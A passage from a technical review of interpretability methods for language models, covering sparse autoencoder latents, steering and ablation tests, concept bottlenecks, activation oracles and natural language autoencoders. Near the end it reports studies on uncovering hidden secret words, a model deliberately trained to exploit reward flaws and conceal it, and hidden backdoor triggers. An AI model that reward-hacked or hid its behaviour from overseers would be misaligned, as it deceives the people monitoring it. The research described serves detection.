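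They therefore scored each latent by how much strengthening it raised the probability of the words it should promote. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, dropping latents with low scores raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602. Filtering can't explain all of the two- to threefold improvement they reported, because their score before filtering was already above the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had found for the same layer. Dropping a latent also drops its concept from the average, so the filtered score covers an easier set of concepts.

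Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed AxBench's weak results for steering with latents to its use of automatically written latent descriptions as concepts. Wu and colleagues admit that these descriptions are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched tags to latents with a version of F1 adjusted for how common each tag was, and kept the 50 best pairs that passed their filters. For several of the sites, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Removing Arad and colleagues' score from the selection made only a modest difference, so the latents' firing patterns predicted steering better here than the AxBench results would suggest.

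This is a good answer to the claim that latents cannot steer, but a weaker one for a researcher who starts with a particular concept. Selecting the 50 best pairs shows that the dictionary contains some good correspondences, but not that it contains one for her concept.

### Latents that match but never fire

A latent can align almost exactly with a concept's direction and still fail to detect the concept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied a small artificial network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, every feature had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, ignoring the sign. But two of these latents, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired in 500 trials with their feature present.

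Both cases involved two features stored in opposite directions, as in the example $h = f_1 - f_2$. The SAE learned one latent for the shared line. This latent fired every time one feature was present and never for the other, because an SAE's latents cannot be negative.

Ablating the latent when only the second feature was present had no effect, because the latent's value was already zero. But forcing it to a negative value, which the SAE itself never produces, strongly increased the second feature in the output. The latent could therefore be used to write that feature but not to read it. A researcher who ran only the ablation would have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

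Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of matched latents are causally inert, should be interpreted with care. It comes from the first run of a deliberately poor SAE and counts the best match for each of the 22 features, however weak. Only about 11% of features in that configuration had a match above 0.9. In a later run, 3 of the 18 latents above that threshold never fired.

Evidence from a real model is thin so far. Bal tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small with a looser threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven latents never fired. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

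### Side effects

When a latent corresponds to several concepts, changing it affects all of them. For example, suppressing French by removing the latent for Romance languages would also affect Spanish and Italian. In Bal's shared line, strengthening the latent for one feature cancels the other.

Interference adds a further side effect. If the researcher changes a latent by an amount $\Delta$, a linear reading of another feature with direction $w_j$ changes by

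$$\Delta\,\langle d_i, w_j\rangle$$

The typical overlap calculated earlier for Gemma-2-2b was 0.02, so removing a latent of strength 1 shifts other readings by only about 0.02. Steering with a strength of 25 shifts them by about 0.5, enough to make many absent features read as present. This may partly explain why stronger steering lowered the instruction-following score for every method in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage", which suits research better than products.

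To measure side effects, Bal divides the intended change by the average change elsewhere:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target}}{\text{average absolute change in everything else}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the target changed no more than anything else. The median ratio for ablation was about 134 in the well-trained artificial case but only 1.6 for the seven latents in GPT-2 Small, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3.

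The average change across the other concepts can hide severe damage to a few closely related ones. Suppose a researcher tracks 100 concepts, and removing one latent wipes out French, Spanish and Italian but leaves the other 97 unchanged. If French is the target, the average change in the other concepts is 2/99, and the specificity is about 50. That score looks excellent even though Spanish and Italian were wiped out too, so she should report the most closely related concepts separately.

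A researcher also needs to compare the intervention with others of the same size. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 learned dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. Every dictionary had a larger effect than random directions of equal length, but on average they did worse than the difference between average activations. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect in question, so a test of one dictionary could have supported either conclusion.

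Worse performance after changing a latent is not enough to confirm the latent's label. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), removing latents associated with brightness worsened the model's estimate of a particle's direction by 12 to 15 degrees. Raising them above their natural values also made the estimate worse. The estimate depended on those values staying in their normal range, but the model did not use a higher value as a signal of more brightness. Testing several strengths revealed this, whereas removing the latents would by itself have seemed to confirm the label.

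### When a concept survives the loss of its best latent

An ablation can also fail to change the model's behaviour because the concept is spread over several latents. Suppose three latents contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the direction for French, and the next layer treats the text as French whenever the total exceeds 0.6. Removing any one latent reduces the total from 1.2 to no less than 0.7, so the model still treats the text as French. It stops doing so if any two are removed, because the total is then at most 0.5. Testing the latents one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

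Removing one latent can leave the same information in others, just as deleting a customer's "home phone" leaves her number on file if it is also in "work phone". An engineer can search every field for the number, but a researcher may not know which latents to search.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs that a behaviour can be spread across several latents when they steered with groups of latents. The usual method ranks latents by how differently they activate on examples with and without the desired behaviour, then uses the top ones. Some low-ranked latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour, probably because of splitting. Increasing the group from 100 to 1,500 latents did not steadily improve steering, and sometimes made it worse.

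Liu and colleagues then reserved places in the group for latents with directions similar to those of the top ones. When the task was to make text less toxic, this raised one method's success rate from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% in Gemma-2-2B. It is therefore reasonable to look for the missing parts of a concept among latents with similar directions, though this may not find all of them. The concept can also be present in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which ablating latents does not change.

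A researcher who wants to remove a concept should ablate progressively larger groups of latents and compare each group's effect with the effect of removing the direction of a probe for the concept. If removing the probe's direction has a much larger effect, the group is probably incomplete. Larger groups also cause more side effects, so she should measure specificity again at each size.

### The test depends on the purpose

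| Purpose | Required test | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Measure precision and recall on new text of every kind the detector will meet, including other languages. Compare with a classifier trained on the whole activation vector. | A similar direction, a convincing description or a successful steering test |
| Explaining the model's behaviour | Ablate the latent on natural inputs, alone and with related latents. Patch in values from matched inputs, and check that the output changes as the concept predicts while other behaviour stays the same. | A high F1, or an effect that appears only at unnaturally high values |
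| Editing the model's behaviour | Test several strengths with the correct sign. Measure the target, closely related concepts and unrelated tasks, and compare with prompting and with random directions of the same length. When removing a concept, also check whether other wordings bring it back. | Good detection, or a change in the target without a measurement of side effects |

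## What to do when no existing concept fits

Gaps between human concepts and a network's latents occur in both directions. A human concept may have no latent, or group of latents, that passes the tests for its purpose. A latent may also recur across seeds and affect the output without fitting any concept people have a word for.

### Recording the gap

The simplest response is to record that nothing fits. An alignment can be partial, but if the researcher leaves the unmatched term out, nobody can tell later whether she searched and found nothing or never searched. Her entry should name the dictionaries she searched, the best score she found, and whether a linear probe can detect the concept from the whole activation vector. If the probe succeeds, the layer encodes the concept but the dictionary has no feature that matches it. If the probe fails, the layer may not represent the concept, or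 may represent it in a form that a linear probe misses.

Some of what a model has learned has no latent to annotate, because it lies in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals between 0.13 and 0.40 for SAEs with 8,192 latents on a range of text and image models. Such figures need a definition, because a residual of 0.3 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained if it is a ratio of squared lengths, but only 9% if it is a ratio of lengths.

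Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what this residual consists of. They took published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts each SAE's error from the original activation vector:

$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + Bx + \text{remainder}$$

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. In the middle layers studied, the part of the error it did not explain stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew wider, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the linear map accounts for half of that, leaving 10%. A wider dictionary might leave only 15% unexplained, but the part the map cannot account for would still be about 10%.

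Some evidence, though not strong, suggests that the linear part of the error consists of features that the SAE has yet to learn and that the remainder is something else. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the remainder left 59%. The latents for the remainder were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing latent values reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the remainder. Both parts affected the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

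Unexplained variance doesn't show how many concepts a dictionary is missing. A feature of strength 1 that is active on one input in 10,000 adds about 0.0001 to the variance. If the total variance is 100, a thousand such features make up only 0.1% of it, so a dictionary could miss all of them and still explain up to 99.9% of the variance. Conversely, unstructured scatter can account for a large share of the variance without containing any concept.

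The share of an SAE's error that is linearly predictable also depends on the text used to train the SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma-2-9b with SAEs trained only on clinical text. It found that the specialized SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text, and that a smaller share of this error was linearly predictable. Part of what a general SAE leaves unexplained is therefore ordinary structure that it lacked the capacity to represent.

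### Agreeing on a shared vocabulary

Database managers can prevent some gaps by having everyone map their fields to one central list, called a metadata registry. ISO/IEC 11179, the international standard for such registries, separates what a field means from how it stores its values. For example, a database that stores a person's height in whole centimetres and one that stores it in inches can both point to the same meaning. The National Information Exchange Model, which American government agencies use to share records, supplies common definitions for things like persons and addresses, plus terms for particular areas of work.

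Mapping each of GTE's 40 databases to a registry would take 40 mappings, compared with 780 to align every pair of databases. But people must agree on the registry's list, and the list may drop distinctions. If it contains only "phone", two databases that both distinguish home phones from work phones will lose that distinction when they exchange records through the registry.

Researchers can train a new network to use a fixed list of concepts instead of trying to match concepts to a finished network's features. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and co-authors introduced in 2020, the first part of the network predicts named concepts and the second part receives only those predictions. For a knee X-ray, the first part might predict bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second would use those predictions to grade the arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct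 that prediction and see whether the grade changes.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast concept bottleneck models with SAEs, which learn their concepts during training. Someone has to choose a bottleneck's concepts before training. In recent versions, a language model can propose them instead of an expert, which saves labour, but any concept that neither the expert nor the language model proposes is still left out.

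The names can also be misleading because a concept's value may carry extra information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to tell albatrosses from hawks, and the only relevant concept on its list is "hooked bill", which applies to both. The first part could output 0.95 for albatrosses and 0.85 for hawks. Both values correctly mean "yes", but the second part can learn that anything above 0.9 is an albatross, so the "hooked bill" value also encodes the species.

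Rounding the values to 0 or 1 closes this channel, but the model can no longer tell the two birds apart. With many concepts on the list, rounding may not be enough, since the first part can get a few labels wrong in a pattern that the second part can use. One check is to train another second part on the correct human labels. If the network's own concept values lead to better answers than those labels do, the values must contain something besides the named concepts.

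### Teaching people a new term

If the model has a useful concept that people lack, people could learn it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, which makes interpretability partly a communication problem that new words could help solve. A good new word should be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information.

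Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training only the numbers that represent each word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word let users control the length of replies. Another made the model's answers more varied when users asked for several.

These experiments show that a model can learn a word for something people want from it. They are weaker evidence that people can learn what the model already represents, because English speakers could already ask for something "long" or "varied".

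A concept can be taught through examples before anyone has a word for it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

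Four players are too few to show how often this works, and these four were among the best in the world. Chess also has an advantage over most subjects, because the strength of a move doesn't depend on how the researchers found the concept. A useless concept should therefore eventually show up in the results.

A new word for a language model's feature may name an artefact of the method rather than something in the model. Earlier tests showed that many latents do not reappear when a dictionary is retrained with another seed, and that partly random dictionaries can score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

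Before coining a word for a latent, a researcher could test whether people can learn the pattern it detects. She could show them half of the inputs on which the latent fires, then ask them to classify the other half, mixed with similar inputs on which it doesn't fire. She should give another group the same task for a latent from an SAE with a frozen random encoder. If that group does equally well, the fact that people can learn the first pattern is not evidence about the network. Even when a latent passes this test, people need time to learn the new word, so coining words suits a few important concepts better than the thousands of unlabeled latents in a dictionary.

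### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Often the right concept exists, but nobody thought to put it on the list. For example, a researcher may have no candidate in mind when asking what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful in such cases. They attribute the disappointing results for detection and steering to tasks where someone supplies the concept in advance. Prompts and ordinary classifiers are strong competitors on those tasks, but neither readily produces a list of concepts that nobody specified.

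Their main evidence is a 2025 study by Movva and co-authors, which used a three-step procedure to look for concepts that predict an outcome in a collection of texts.

1. Train an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, such as headlines.
2. Select the latents whose values best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis about what attracts readers.

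This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models or skipping the SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Other teams have used similar methods to compare models or examine training data. One team found that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, handled archaic spellings in historical texts better than the 7-billion-parameter version. Another found that, in recorded comparisons of chatbot replies, people often preferred toxic ones.

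An unreliable latent does less damage here than in a detector. Once researchers have described the concept, they can label the texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the latent missed half of the relevant headlines, the new labels will cover the ones it missed. The test needs fresh texts, since some latents will have predicted clicks by luck in the texts used to select them.

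Peng and colleagues acknowledge that others consider detection and steering more important, and that the distinction between known and unknown concepts may not explain every result. After the negative findings on those tasks, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

The method also has a limit that matters more for a mapping, which is that it is better at finding familiar concepts missing from the researcher's list than concepts that ordinary language has no good words for. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not specify it beforehand, even if she would recognize it at once. Surprise, for example, is a familiar idea, although she may not have known that it predicts clicks. The third step describes each latent in ordinary words, so a latent that those words fit badly will tend to get a vague or wrong description and then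 fail the test.

### Describing whole activations in sentences

A researcher can also have a language model describe the whole activation vector instead of mapping latents one at a time. Sentences can combine familiar words to express ideas that no list of concepts includes.

One way to describe a feature that fits no existing concept is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activation vectors into a model's input at placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained this model, the oracle, on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions and about the words before or after the activation. They then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without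 saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test involving hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

A question can suggest its own answer, however, and the researcher has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their system has two language models. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average error of this round trip:

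$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This formula does not require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The descriptions preserved 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries, and eventually 60% to 80%.

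Written descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian kept appearing in descriptions of its activations well before the reply began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

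#### Useful descriptions with false details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Using only the autoencoders' descriptions, a separate language model answered classification questions about the original texts with 79% to 86% accuracy. Yet the texts contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the individual claims in the descriptions. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description also mentioned a real name, but gave three different ones, all wrong.

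An unsupported claim can still be true, because a description may correctly report something that the model inferred and the text never states, but this doesn't justify invented names.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the autoencoder's training objective permits false descriptions, because a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Likewise, if everyone in an office calls a customer "the dentist from Lyon", a colleague will find the right file even if the customer is a plumber from Lille.

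Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released system by using its reconstructor to choose between pairs of descriptions. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test selected the description whose vector was closer to the real activation. It selected the real description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but over a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such altered pairs, the standard error was 6.7 points, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

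Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the objective. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and it is correctly described as "east or west". The reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best guess is the average of the possible directions. That average is zero with or without the description, so the description earns no reward. They instead had the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation, where ruling out north and south does help. Across three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

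#### Catching invented claims

Several checks can catch false claims, though each one misses some.

- **Compare the description with the text.** This exposes wrong names and quotations, but it cannot test a claim about what the model believes or plans.
- **Look for repetition.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than details. For oracles, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar method that samples several answers and keeps those that agree. A mistake that the system makes consistently would survive both.
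- **Delete a claim and reconstruct the activation again.** On average, removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
- **Edit the description and intervene.** When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and added the difference between the two reconstructed vectors to the activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

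Editing a description is the most direct way to check whether its content matters, but it doesn't establish what kind of representation the description captured. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave more odd numbers. They took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the task's instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

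Training can also reduce false claims in the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but lost some sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Accuracy alone is a poor target, because a vague sentence like "the model is processing text" is true of every activation.

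#### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

A description of a model's activations can be accurate but add nothing to what a reader could learn from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on a common set of tests, a language model given only the input text matched or beat methods that describe activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) set a harder task, predicting how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. The predictor saw the transcript and could consult an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that such tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

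Their own tests were more favourable. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The descriptions revealed information that the model represented but did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions may offer less of an advantage when a stronger model can read the essay.

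Descriptions also helped investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The clue was a motive that connected many odd habits. The SAE had latents for individual habits but none for the motive.

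This method takes far more compute than an SAE. Describing each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.
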